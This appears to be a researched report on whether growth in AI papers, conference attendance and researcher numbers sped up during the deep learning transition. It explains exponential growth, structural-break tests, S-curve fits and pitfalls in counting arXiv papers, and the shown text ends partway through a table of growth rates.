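# Growth of machine learning papers, conference attendance and researcher numbers across the deep learning transition

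## What is being counted and why a break would matter

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that require intelligence in people. Machine learning is the part of AI in which programs find patterns in data, whereas older programs followed rules that someone had written. Deep learning is a form of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, loosely modeled on the brain. During the deep learning transition, between about 2010 and 2015, deep learning became the leading method in speech and image recognition and then spread across machine learning.

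Far more people work on AI now than did before the deep learning transition, and they publish far more papers. Research effort (the amount of work that goes into AI research) may have grown at a modest pace until deep learning arrived and then begun to grow faster. Or it may have been growing by about the same percentage every year since long before 2010, in which case the full lecture halls of the late 2010s were the expected result of that growth. The question is whether there was a break, meaning a lasting change in the growth rate, around 2010–2015.

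AI researchers usually date their field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Its methods have changed several times since. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) describes a first period of symbolic methods, which put logical rules into computers, followed in the 1980s by expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge and rules of thumb. The field's growth was also uneven. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that the research community grew steadily through the 1970s, when popular histories place the first "AI winter", a period of scarce money and low interest. It places the real winter in the late 1980s, after a government-funded bubble burst. Statistical machine learning gained ground from the 1990s. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural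 network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. Allowed five guesses per picture, it missed the right label in 15.3 percent of cases, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Many of the ideas behind it dated from the 1950s and 1980s, but Klinger and colleagues credit a greater supply of data, software and hardware, above all graphics processors that manufacturers had developed for video games. By 2015 deep learning was the standard approach to recognising images and speech.

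### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage each year, called its growth rate. In an example from *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020), a field with 100 publications that grows 10 percent a year has 110 the next year and 121 the year after. The second increase is larger because the 10 percent applies to 110 publications rather than 100.

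The doubling time is the number of years a quantity takes to double. For a yearly growth rate *r*, written as a decimal, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *r*), where ln is the natural logarithm and ln(1 + *r*) is the continuous growth rate. At 10 percent, it is 0.693 / 0.0953, or about 7.3 years. For modest rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same result.

| Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Multiple after ten years |
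|---|---|---|
| 4.1% | 17.3 years | 1.5 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| 40% | 2.1 years | 29 |

The top row is the growth rate of the scientific literature as a whole, which Bornmann and colleagues estimated from four large databases. It is a useful baseline because a field that grows at 4 percent a year is only keeping its share of science.

Exponential growth always looks like a recent take-off on an ordinary plot, where equal distances represent equal numbers, and this causes much of the trouble in this subject. If the series that starts at 100 and grows by 10 percent a year runs for fifty years, it ends at about 11,700. In year 25 it has reached only 1,083, less than a tenth of its final height, and it does not pass half that height until year 43. The growth rate is the same throughout, but the plot shows a long flat stretch and then a steep climb, which may lead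 a reader to look for a cause around year 40. Where the climb appears to start depends on when the plot is drawn. A plot drawn in year 25 would have had the same shape, with the climb apparently starting in the teens.

A logarithmic plot removes the illusion because its vertical axis gives equal distances to equal multiples, so going from 100 to 200 takes as much space as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a break appears as a change in slope. Real data fluctuate, so it takes formal tests to tell whether an apparent change in slope is more than noise.

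Shares of an all-time total mislead in the same way, as the historian of science Derek de Solla Price noticed decades ago. Price (1951), *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, reports that the literature of physics doubled every ten or eleven years, and calculates that scientists working at the then-current rate could have produced everything published up to that point in about sixteen years. That figure depends only on the doubling time (11 / ln 2 is 15.9), so it would have been the same thirty years earlier if the growth had been the same. Steady exponential growth also explains Price's best-known line, that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive now, so the line doesn't identify a special moment in history. It appears on the first page of *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*. Price first published it in 1963, and Wang and Barabási (2021),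 in *Big Science*, repeat it with the same percentages almost sixty years later.

Klinger and colleagues collected AI papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before or without formal publication, and found that 94 percent appeared after 2012. A surge brought on by deep learning could explain that share, but so could steady growth with no break. A series growing by 44 percent every year would also have 94 percent of its total in its last seven and two-thirds years. That is very fast growth, and yearly counts are needed to show whether AI papers on arXiv were already growing at close to that rate before 2012.

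### Effort, output and interest

The natural unit of research effort is the researcher-year, one person doing research for one year. Nobody counts researcher-years in AI. The counts that do exist were collected for other purposes and fall into three kinds.

Counts of people come closest to measuring research effort. A headcount is the number of people doing AI research at a given time, under some stated definition, and the number of new PhDs roughly indicates how many are joining them. Even a good headcount is an imperfect measure of effort, because it counts a professor who teaches for half the year as one researcher, although they contribute only half a researcher-year.

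Paper counts measure a field's output. Price thought it reasonable to suppose that the amount published in a year is proportional to the number of people working in the field, and reported that rough calculations bore this out for what were then recent years. If so, papers and people grow at the same rate, and either can be used to measure growth. But the number of papers a database records is the product of three things: the number of researchers, the number of papers each produces in a year, and the database's coverage, which is the share of all relevant papers it captures. If the number of researchers rises by 10 percent a year, papers per researcher by 2 percent and coverage by 5 percent, then recorded papers rise by 17.8 percent a year and double in 4.2 years, while the number of researchers doubles in 7.3. A sudden change in papers per researcher or in coverage also produces a bend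 in the paper count, even when research effort has not changed.

Price warned in the 1951 paper that making a measurement is much easier than finding out what one has measured. Price ranked two difficulties highest, deciding which papers belong to the field and deciding which are good enough to count. Giving every paper equal weight does not harm an index of activity as long as the mix of good and bad papers stays roughly constant, as Price believed it had in the period studied. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey of AI, similarly treats publications as a signal of research activity, not quality, and notes that some research never appears in the databases.

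The boundary of AI is especially hard to draw because the label goes in and out of fashion. In the 1980s, according to a history column in Communications of the ACM, any software that automated a complex process by applying encoded rules was called an expert system. In the 1990s, companies sold the same basic idea as "business logic". Programmers kept doing similar work, but a count of "AI" would have shown them leaving the field. The reverse can happen when the label is popular, as people who have always done statistics or signal processing start to describe their work as machine learning. Such relabelling changes the count without changing what anyone does, and it is most likely when a field becomes fashionable, which is also when one would be looking for a break.

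Conference attendance measures interest, which can differ widely from research effort. Researchers attend, but so do students deciding what to work on, recruiters, investors and engineers who want to know what is new. *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* (Buchanan, 2005) recalls that the expert-systems boom of the 1980s raised attendance at the national AI conferences for enough years to bring the American Association for Artificial Intelligence substantial income, and that trade shows grew up alongside the talks. The column in *Communications of the ACM* reports that combined attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply from a peak in 1986 and reached its low point around 1999. But it found no evidence that AI courses disappeared from universities or that established AI professors left in large numbers for other areas. Grants did become harder to get, which reduced opportunities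 for graduate students and postdocs, so research effort probably fell too, but very likely by less than attendance did. A series that starts in the late 1990s therefore starts from the bottom of a slump, and some of its early growth is recovery.

More recently, the meaning of attendance has changed. The figures in Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) include people who joined online as well as those who travelled, and watching a few talks from home is a much smaller commitment than travelling overseas for a week.

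All these counts can be yearly figures or running totals. Under steady exponential growth the two rise at the same rate, but after a break they can differ greatly. If a field's yearly output has long grown by 10 percent a year and starts to grow by 30 percent, the running total grows by only 12 percent in the first year after the change and by about 16 percent in the third, because the old work still makes up most of it. Bornmann and colleagues fit their curves to running totals, which suits a study covering centuries. Over a window as short as 2010–2015, a running total would hide much of any break in growth.

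Price concluded long ago that sudden advances by individual researchers do not noticeably disturb the growth of a literature. If so, the ImageNet result, however important to the field, should not have changed how fast the number of papers grew. His evidence was thin, consisting mainly of the abstracts in one physics journal and the papers on a single branch of algebra, and the algebra papers stopped growing exponentially around 1880 and settled into a constant yearly output. Bornmann and colleagues, with far more data, found that five segments with different growth rates describe the history of science better than fewer, and they link the changes to events such as industrialisation and the Second World War. So growth rates do change, and money and politics seem more likely causes than discoveries. Deep learning was a discovery that also attracted large investments from corporations and venture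 capitalists, so neither finding is much help in predicting its effect on growth.

### Why forecasters care

Much of the interest in this question comes from people forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do virtually any cognitive task a human can. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, adds the condition that it should cost no more than paying a human to do the work. Forecasters who take an inside view consider how AI systems work and what they still need. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives the example of a forecast based on how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable system. Forecasters who take an outside view use base rates and broad trends, without judging how close current systems are to AGI. Davidson illustrates the outside view with a person who went into isolation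 in 1956 and received one update a year, on the resources that had gone into AI research and the fact that nobody had yet built AGI.

For someone in that position, growth in research effort is a large part of the available evidence, and a break could alter the forecast in two ways. Faster growth means more effort in each coming year and so, in a model like Davidson's, more chances of success per year. A break might also be a reason to treat deep learning as a new enterprise. The decades of failure before it would then be evidence about a different and smaller enterprise, and would count less against success soon. Either argument could hold without the other, since effort could speed up while researchers kept trying much the same things, and a new method could become dominant in a field that was growing no faster than before. Both arguments need a figure for how fast effort has grown, which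 is hard to find. None of the sources that Davidson reviewed directly reported the growth in the number of AI researchers. They gave headcounts for single dates, increases in attendance and increases in papers, and the growth rates that Davidson drew from them differed by a factor of seven.

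## How to tell a break from a continuing exponential

These widely differing growth estimates are compatible with either a break around 2012 or no break. Economists, climate scientists and medical researchers also have trouble distinguishing the two in their own time series, and their tests can be used on counts of papers and people.

A hypothetical field that publishes 1,000 papers in 2000 and grows by 11 percent a year, doubling every 6.6 years, publishes about 8,060 papers in 2020. If its growth rises to 20 percent a year from 2012, it publishes about 15,040 that year.

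| Year | Papers, steady 11% | Natural logarithm | Papers, 20% from 2012 | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,000 | 6.91 | 1,000 | 6.91 |
| 2004 | 1,518 | 7.33 | 1,518 | 7.33 |
| 2008 | 2,305 | 7.74 | 2,305 | 7.74 |
| 2012 | 3,498 | 8.16 | 3,498 | 8.16 |
| 2016 | 5,311 | 8.58 | 7,254 | 8.89 |
| 2020 | 8,062 | 9.00 | 15,043 | 9.62 |

On an ordinary plot, both series curve upward. The second steepens abruptly in 2012, but this is easy to miss because the curve is already getting steeper and yearly counts usually scatter. On a logarithmic plot, the steady series rises by 0.42 every four years throughout. The other follows the same line until 2012, then rises by 0.73 every four years.

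### One line or two

The test begins with the logarithm of each year's count. An analyst fits one straight line by least squares, choosing the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the data as small as possible:

ln *y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt* + *e*(*t*)

Here *y*(*t*) is the count in year *t*, *a* is the starting level, *b* is the slope and *e*(*t*) is that year's deviation from the line. The slope is the continuous growth rate, so the yearly growth rate is exp(*b*) − 1. The analyst then fits two lines that meet at a break year *T*:

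ln *y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt* + *d* · max(0, *t* − *T*) + *e*(*t*)

The new term is zero up to the break year and grows by *d* every year after it, so *d* is the change in slope. In the invented field, *b* is 0.104 and *d* is 0.078. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, since setting *d* to zero gives the single line. The improvement is evidence of a break only if it is larger than chance would usually produce.

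A high R², the share of the variation that a fit explains, does not rule out a break. The invented series that breaks in 2012 contains no noise, yet a single line through it has an R² of 0.98. The line's growth rate, 14 percent a year, is wrong for every year in the series. The fit's errors reveal the break, because the data lie above the line at both ends and 17 percent below it in 2012.

A sudden jump needs a term of its own. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, a study of methods for judging health interventions, use an equation that separates the two kinds of change. Applied to logarithms, it is:

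ln *y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt* + *c* · *D*(*t*) + *d* · (*t* − *T*) · *D*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

*D*(*t*) is 0 before the break year and 1 from then on. The coefficient *c* measures a shift in level, and *d* measures a change in slope. Only a change in slope counts as a break. Suppose a database adds a large batch of conference proceedings in 2012 and records 40 percent more papers from then on. The logarithm of the paper count jumps by 0.34 and then rises at its old slope. The database records about 11,290 papers in 2020 instead of 8,060, even though the same amount of research was done.

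Slow changes in coverage are harder to catch than sudden ones. Suppose the number of papers published grows by 11 percent a year, and a database expands its coverage by 7 percent a year from 2010 to 2015, or about 40 percent in total. Recorded papers would grow by nearly 19 percent a year for those five years and then return to 11 percent. Anyone who tested the series in 2015 would find an apparent break, and would need several more years of data to see that growth had returned to its earlier rate.

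Whether the lines fitted before and after a possible break should meet depends on what is being measured. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) fit temperature records both ways in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*. They consider joined lines more physically realistic and note that unjoined lines tend to strengthen the impression that the trend has changed. Joined lines are also more realistic for research effort, since a field can't double its workforce overnight. But paper counts can jump when a database adds many records at once, so it is safer to try both fits for them.

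### Dates chosen beforehand and dates found by searching

When the analyst has picked a year before looking at the data, the classic tool is the Chow test. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a lecture course on the subject, builds it from the two sums of squared misses, *S*₁ for the single line and *S*₂ for the model with a break:

*F* = [(*S*₁ − *S*₂) / *k*] / [*S*₂ / (*n* − *m*)]

Here *n* is the number of data points, and the model with a break has *m* coefficients, *k* of them extra. The numerator of *F* is the improvement per extra coefficient, and the denominator is the ordinary noise. With 21 yearly points and one extra coefficient, *F* exceeds 4.4 by chance only 5 percent of the time. If the invented field's counts scatter independently by about 10 percent around their trend, its break gives an *F* of roughly 27, which is very strong evidence of a break.

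For AI, the obvious candidate is 2012, the year of the ImageNet result. The advantage of this date is that it comes from the history of the field and not from the counts. But people suspect a break there partly because the counts rose so steeply afterwards, and Beaulieu and colleagues warn that a test prompted by the same observations it uses will overstate significance. A scientific result also takes time to change the size of a field. A student drawn into machine learning by ImageNet, for example, might have finished a PhD around 2018. An analyst who would accept any year from 2010 to 2015 is already searching for the date.

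To search for a break year without overstating the evidence, the analyst can use the sup-F or Quandt–Andrews test, which computes *F* for every candidate year and keeps the largest value. Years too close to either end leave one of the lines with almost no data, so Hansen recommends leaving out the first and last 15 percent of the series. The largest *F* has to exceed a higher threshold than the *F* for a year chosen beforehand, because noise always makes some year look best and the search picks it. With one coefficient under test, the large-sample threshold at the 1 percent level is 6.6 for a date chosen beforehand and 12.2 for a date found by searching.

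Even the stricter threshold can be too lenient. Hansen tests a forecasting equation for quarterly US output from 1960 to 2011, about 200 observations, and finds very strong evidence of a break according to the standard tables (*p* = 0.008). When he simulates the distribution for that dataset, the *p*-value rises to 0.106, which is not significant. The best estimate of the break date is the end of 1980. One standard method puts it between 1979 and 1982 with 90 percent confidence, while another, designed to be more reliable for small breaks, gives a range of 1981 to 2011.

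A series may also break more than once. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, review the Bai–Perron method, which looks for the set of break dates that minimises the total squared error, subject to a minimum length for each segment. A series of *n* points contains at most *n*(*n* + 1)/2 possible segments, so a computer can fit each one once and then find the combination with the smallest total error. This avoids trying every combination of dates, which would take far too long in a large dataset. To test for any breaks at all, Casini and Perron favour a test against an unknown number of breaks up to some maximum, usually five. It can detect patterns that a one-break test can miss, such as a growth rate that changes and later returns to its original value. A database that expands for a few years and then stops would produce this pattern. They also cite a result showing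 that finding breaks one at a time, a shortcut that works in many settings, fails for changes in the slope of a trend.

### What twenty or thirty yearly points can show

These methods come from fields with long time series. Antoshin, Berg and Souto (2008), in *Testing for Structural Breaks in Small Samples*, report that the Bai–Perron tests work well in large samples but are substantially inaccurate in small ones. They show that simulating new thresholds for each dataset improves the tests in samples as small as 50 observations. A yearly series on AI research would have to start around 1970 to be that long.

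Searching for the date of a break also reduces power, the chance of detecting a real break. In *Testing for Structural Breaks at Unknown Time*, El-Shagi and Giesen (2010) simulated series of 100 points with a break in the middle. They made each break just large enough to count as significant if the date were known, so a test at the right date would detect it about half the time. With the date unknown, even the best tests detected it less than 40 percent of the time.

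The larger difficulty is autocorrelation, the tendency of one year's deviation to carry over into the next. Paper counts are bound to have it, since the same people, grants and databases persist from year to year. A run of high counts then looks like a new trend. Beaulieu and colleagues found several changes in the rate of warming after 1970 when they ignored autocorrelation in a temperature record, but none when they allowed for it.

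If 60 percent of each year's deviation in the invented field carries over to the next year, the uncertainty about the change in slope grows by about 60 percent, and *F* falls from about 27 to about 10. That much carryover is at the high end of what Turner and colleagues found in published health series. The lower *F* still exceeds the 1 percent threshold for a break date chosen beforehand, but not the one for a date found by searching. (The exact thresholds differ somewhat for trending series, for which Casini and Perron describe special tests.) With this carryover, a near-doubling of the growth rate is a borderline case in twenty-one years of data.

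Measuring the autocorrelation and correcting for it is also unreliable. Turner and colleagues simulated 10,000 series in each of 800 scenarios, and every method they tried underestimated the autocorrelation. The resulting confidence intervals were generally too narrow, and the usual test for autocorrelation performed poorly except in long series.

Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, calculated how large a change at a known date in the middle of a series must be for an analyst to detect it 80 percent of the time. With 20 points and an autocorrelation of 0.5, the slope has to change by half the standard deviation of the yearly disturbances. If that standard deviation is about 10 percent, growth of 11 percent must rise to nearly 17 percent. With 60 points, a rise to about 13 percent is enough. Breaks nearer either end need to be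 larger, and results for 10-point series were unreliable throughout. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a study of learning losses during pandemic school closures, concludes that a few points can suffice. But school closures had a known date, and the study notes that multiple interventions and non-linear effects make the design difficult. AI around 2012 has more in common with those difficult conditions than with the school closures.

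Failing to find a break is weak evidence that there was none. In the temperature record that Beaulieu and colleagues examined most closely, the fitted rate of warming rose by 53 percent after 2012, but they could not conclude that the rate had changed. With 54 yearly points from 1970 to 2023, they could have detected only an increase of more than 100 percent. The smallest detectable increase shrinks as data accumulate. For a speed-up that began in 2010, it is 84 percent with data to 2024 and 39 percent with data to 2040. The website Skeptical Science points out that eight of the ten years from 2015 were above the earlier trend, and describes a newer analysis of the same question.

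### The growth of science as a whole

Bornmann and colleagues applied segmented regression, which fits joined lines and estimates the years where they break, to four databases of scientific literature. The records begin between 1665 and 1900, depending on the database, and run to 2018. The model allows each database its own level and growth rate. They compared models by the Bayesian information criterion, a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra coefficients, so lower is better. A single exponential scored 2,019, two segments 67, three −360 and four −549.85. Adding a fifth segment around the Second World War improved the score by only 0.04, and they report growth rates for the four-segment model.

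| Period | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| To 1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1809–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

The last row is a better baseline for AI than the 4.1 percent average over the whole period. Growth since the 1940s has been slightly higher, at 5.5 percent, in the physical and technical sciences, which include computer science. No segment in the table closely resembles a field that doubles every four years. The breaks are also modest, changing the growth rate by at most a factor of two, and the analysis used centuries of data to find them.

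The supplement by Bornmann and colleagues gives standard errors of about one year for the 1809 break, six for 1881 and three for 1952. These are probably too small, because the analysis uses running totals, which barely change from one year to the next, and sets autocorrelation aside because R² exceeds 0.99. A high R² does not remove autocorrelation, and running totals almost always produce one. The broad pattern appears in four databases and seems more reliable than the dates.

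Segmented regression also finds breaks that don't reflect changes in the growth of science. In an earlier study, Bornmann and colleagues counted the references in papers from 1980 to 2012 by the year of the work cited. Science appeared to shrink in the final segment because the newest papers had not yet had time to gather citations. Growth rates in the study also differed greatly by source. Publications in one database grew by about 3 percent a year from 1980 to 2012, while cited works grew by about 8 percent a year from the period between the world wars to the start of this century. Bornmann and colleagues suspect that the database covered only a small part of the literature, and that the citation figure is too high because researchers lose interest in old papers. In AI, splicing together two sources with a gap of that size could easily create what looks like a break.

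### Successive S-curves

Some forecasters reject the exponential altogether. Price himself expected science to follow an S-curve, growing exponentially at first and then levelling off as it ran short of people and money. Bornmann and colleagues tested a single S-curve on all publications, and it fitted worse than a single exponential. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, propose that AI grows in a series of S-curves, each starting before the last has finished:

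*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ + Σ *Aᵢ* / (1 + exp(−(*t* − *mᵢ*) / *wᵢ*))

*N*(*t*) is a running total. Each wave *i* has a ceiling *Aᵢ*, a midpoint *mᵢ* at which it grows fastest in absolute numbers, and a width *wᵢ*. Well before its midpoint, a wave grows almost exponentially, at a rate of exp(1/*wᵢ*) − 1, so on a logarithmic plot it is a nearly straight line that later bends towards the horizontal. When a new, faster wave overtakes an old one, the slope rises, which looks like a break. The S-curve model therefore allows for a speed-up around 2012, but only a temporary one.

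Jin and colleagues fitted the model to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They found three waves, with ceilings of about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems and midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024. The widths of the last two waves imply early growth of about 15 and 26 percent a year. They date the start of the third wave to around 2009. They also fitted a single S-curve to AI papers on arXiv from 2008 to 2023, which gave a ceiling of 388,933 papers and a midpoint near the end of 2024. They conclude that the current wave is growing at its fastest and will fade around 2035–2040 without a theoretical breakthrough.

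Jin and colleagues' main evidence is closeness of fit. On the systems data, the three S-curves have an R² of 0.9996, against 0.945 for a single exponential. But the exponential has far fewer coefficients, and they fitted raw totals rather than logarithms, so the last few years, which have by far the largest numbers, dominate the result. They also tried a log-periodic power law, a formula best known from work on financial bubbles. It scores 168.9 on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra coefficients, practically the same as the S-curves' 168.6. Since two formulas of such different shape fit the past about equally well, the fit is little help in predicting future growth.

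Running totals make any such fit look more certain than it is. If a field publishes 500 more papers than expected in 2015, that one surprise raises the total for 2015 and for every year after it. *Spatiotemporal Evolution of Ebola Virus Disease at Sub-National Level* makes this criticism of models of the 2014 epidemic in West Africa, most of which relied on cumulative cases. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review of that work, found that confidence intervals for how fast the disease spread were about 85 percent narrower in models fitted to running totals than in models fitted to weekly or similar counts. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, warn that common fitting practices can produce large errors together with unwarranted confidence, which makes the errors hard to notice.

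The ceiling is the least certain part of the fit. Well before its midpoint, an S-curve is nearly equal to *A* · exp((*t* − *m*)/*w*), where *A* is the ceiling, *m* is the midpoint and *w* sets the growth rate, so early data can't determine *A* and *m* separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by *w* ln 2 leaves that expression unchanged. For the arXiv curve the shift is 2.1 years, so a doubled ceiling of 778,000 papers with a midpoint in early 2027 would match the early data just as well. Only a slight bend in the last few points distinguishes the two curves, and both datasets end before the fitted midpoint. Fits to individual arXiv subjects put the midpoint, where growth is fastest, anywhere from 2018 to 2026.

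It is also strange to forecast a ceiling on a running total, because the total can stop growing only if people stop publishing. Taken literally, the arXiv curve implies that AI papers peak at about 31,500 a year in late 2024 and fall to about 4,400 in 2035, their level in late 2014. If yearly output levelled off, the total would keep rising in a straight line. An S-curve in yearly output is much more reasonable, and the growth rate of yearly counts would fall as output approached its ceiling.

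### Years before the break

All of these tests compare growth after a date with growth before it, so a series needs several earlier years. In the invented field, with 10 percent scatter and no autocorrelation, the thirteen points from 2000 to 2012 give a 95 percent interval of 9 to 13 percent a year for the earlier growth rate. If the series starts in 2008, the five points to 2012 give an interval of 4 to 18 percent. If it starts in 2010, the interval is −3 to 28 percent, and later growth of 20 percent could be a sharp acceleration or a slowdown. Autocorrelation widens all these intervals. A series that starts in 2013 has no earlier growth to compare with, however long it runs.

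Several of the AI series start around 2008, the first year of the arXiv counts that Jin and colleagues used. The first years of a data source are often its least reliable, because its coverage is still expanding. Bornmann and colleagues discarded the first five years of every database as a probable artefact. Doing the same with a series that begins in 2008 would remove every year up to and including 2012. Such a series can still show that AI has grown much faster than science as a whole, which has grown 5 percent a year, but showing that AI's growth sped up requires comparable counts from the 1990s and 2000s.

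## Papers posted on arXiv

Most counts of AI papers come from arXiv. Physicists started it in 1991, and mathematicians and computer scientists gradually followed (Lemire, 2026, *Research paper overload*). Volunteer moderators check submissions for relevance but do not peer-review them, so papers usually appear within days. Yearly arXiv counts therefore track when research was done more closely than counts of journal articles, which can lag by a year or more.

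Authors choose the category for each paper. The most relevant here are cs.AI (artificial intelligence), cs.LG (machine learning), cs.CV (computer vision), cs.CL (language) and stat.ML (machine learning within statistics). Many counts add cs.NE (neural and evolutionary computing) and cs.RO (robotics). arXiv opened its computer science section in 1998, absorbing an older archive for computational linguistics, and added a statistics section, which includes stat.ML, in 2007. A count of machine learning papers since the 1990s therefore draws on categories that did not all exist at the start.

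An author picks one main category for a paper and can cross-list it in others. arXiv's tables count new papers and cross-listings separately. *Article statistics for 2025* gives the economics entry for January as 161 + 42, meaning 161 new papers and 42 cross-listed from elsewhere. Adding up category totals that include cross-listings counts many papers two or three times. Klinger and colleagues found about 139,000 entries in cs.AI, cs.LG, cs.NE and stat.ML but just under 89,000 different papers, an average of 1.56 categories per paper. If this average stays constant, double counting inflates every year's count by the same factor and does not affect the growth rate. But if the average rose from 1.1 to 1.6 over ten years, it would add about 4 percentage points to the apparent yearly growth.

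Following a single category avoids the double counting, but authors' habits in choosing categories change over time. The 2021 edition of Stanford's AI Index reports that cs.LG grew tenfold between 2015 and 2020, while seven AI categories together grew a little over sixfold. Klinger and colleagues found that topics typical of cs.NE became relatively less common during the 2010s, even though neural networks were taking over the field. AI's growth would therefore be overstated by counting cs.LG alone and understated by counting cs.NE alone. The safest method is to count each paper once across a fixed, broad set of categories.

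### A quarter-century of AI papers

*The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020) has the longest series of this kind. It covers 117,509 papers from 1993 to 2019 in eight AI-related arXiv categories, with duplicates removed. Authors posted 33,396 of those papers in 2019, or 3.8 an hour, which was 148 times the 1994 rate. For deep learning papers, the 2019 rate was 1,064 times the 1994 rate. The dataset includes 46,097 people whose first AI paper on arXiv appeared in 2019, about 175 times the 1994 rate.

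Spread over 25 years, these enormous ratios become much more ordinary growth rates.

| Series, 1994–2019 | Increase | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | 148 times | 22% | 3.5 years |
| Deep learning papers | 1,064 times | 32% | 2.5 years |
| New authors | 175 times | 23% | 3.4 years |

The deep learning ratio is uncertain because Tang and colleagues also write that a deep learning paper appeared every 0.87 hours in 2019, which would make the increase about 820-fold. The yearly growth rate hardly changes (31 percent instead of 32), but the ratio is sensitive to small differences because the starting point is about one paper a month. A "new author" is also only someone new to arXiv, who may have worked in the field for decades.

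Tang and colleagues remark that the number of AI papers has grown roughly tenfold every six years, or about 47 percent a year. Over 25 years, that rate would multiply the count by nearly 15,000, so it can't describe the whole period, though it may fairly describe the later part.

Growth was slower at first and much faster later, a change that the averages in the table don't show. The 1994 rate was 148 times lower than the 2019 rate of 33,396 papers a year, which implies about 225 papers in 1994. Steady growth of 22 percent a year between those two counts would have produced a total of about 183,000 papers by the end of 2019, but the actual total is 117,509. Most of the yearly counts in between must therefore be well below what steady growth would give. The starting figure is uncertain, since Tang and colleagues also mention fewer than 30 papers a year at the start. But even from 30 papers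 in 1994, steady growth to the 2019 count would have produced about 136,000 papers, still more than the actual total.

These three figures are not enough to date the change in growth. Several break years are possible if the count grew at one constant rate before the break and another after it. With a break in 2007, growth of 7 percent a year followed by 41 percent reproduces the first year's count, the last year's count and the total. With a break in 2012, the rates are 14 and 45 percent, and with a break in 2014, they are 16 and 50 percent. A gradual acceleration would also fit.

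One piece of evidence suggests that growth in AI papers was already speeding up in the years before the ImageNet result. Tang and colleagues report the share of days in a year on which anyone posted an AI paper: 27 percent in 1993–1999, 48 percent in 2000–2007 and 92 percent in 2008–2013. If papers arrived at random, a share *p* would imply −ln(1 − *p*) papers a day, or about 115, 240 and 920 papers a year in the three periods. Growth would then have been 10 percent a year between the midpoints of the first two periods and 21 percent a year between those of the last two. These estimates are rough. People post in batches and less often at weekends, so the true numbers were higher, and once nearly every day has a paper, the share is a poor measure of how many there are.

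Some of the movement in arXiv counts around 2012 comes from older papers that were uploaded late. In early 2013 the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence uploaded old proceedings, some from the 1980s, so a count by submission date assigns decades of earlier work to 2013. Counting by the date of the latest revision would be worse, because it moves papers towards the present. A third of the AI papers that Tang and colleagues counted for 2019 had been updated at least twice.

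### The 23-month doubling time

The often-repeated claim that the number of AI papers doubles about every 23 months comes from *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022), a paper on forecasting which concepts AI researchers will combine next. The introduction gives the doubling time as a reason why researchers might need such a tool, and refers to a plot of monthly papers in the arXiv categories cs.AI, cs.LG, cs.NE and stat.ML. Neither the introduction nor the plot's caption gives a fitting method, a margin of error or a starting year.

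A count that doubles every 23 months grows 44 percent a year. The dataset behind the paper runs from 1992 to 2020, but the growth rate can't have held for that long. At that rate, the count would have grown about 8,400-fold between 1994 and 2019, but Tang and colleagues found 148-fold growth in a similar set of categories. Given their 2019 count, the same rate would mean that arXiv received about four AI papers in 1994.

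The figure does fit the late 2010s. The AI Index counts 5,478 papers in its seven categories in 2015 and 34,736 in 2020, which is growth of 45 percent a year and a doubling time of 22.5 months. (The report describes this as growth over six years, but the counts are five years apart. A six-year period would give 36 percent a year.) Deep learning papers, which researchers identified by analysing abstracts, grew almost sixfold in five years, or about 43 percent a year. So in this period deep learning grew about as fast on arXiv as AI in general.

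The available counts for the years since 2020 are poorer. The software vendor MoClaw reports 17,635 papers in cs.AI, cs.CL, cs.LG and cs.CV in 2018 and 114,888 in 2025, an increase of 31 percent a year. MoClaw's company blog is a weak source, but a separate scrape in *AI Research Is Eating Itself* (2026) gives figures of similar size. It found 106,000 papers in cs.AI, cs.LG, cs.CL and stat.ML between January 2025 and March 2026, or about 85,000 a year without computer vision. The S-curve that Jin and colleagues fitted to arXiv papers has already failed, since it implied a peak of about 31,500 papers a year in late 2024.

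Joining these counts into one series could wrongly suggest that growth nearly stopped, because Tang and colleagues report 33,396 papers for 2019 and the AI Index reports 34,736 for 2020. The two sets of categories overlap heavily, and the mismatch between the sources most likely comes from cross-listing. For example, a physics paper that its author cross-listed in cs.LG may appear in one count and not in the other. Each rate below uses counts from a single source where possible.

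| Period | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 12–16% | 4.6–6.2 years | Inferred from the totals in Tang and colleagues, for break years between 2007 and 2014 |
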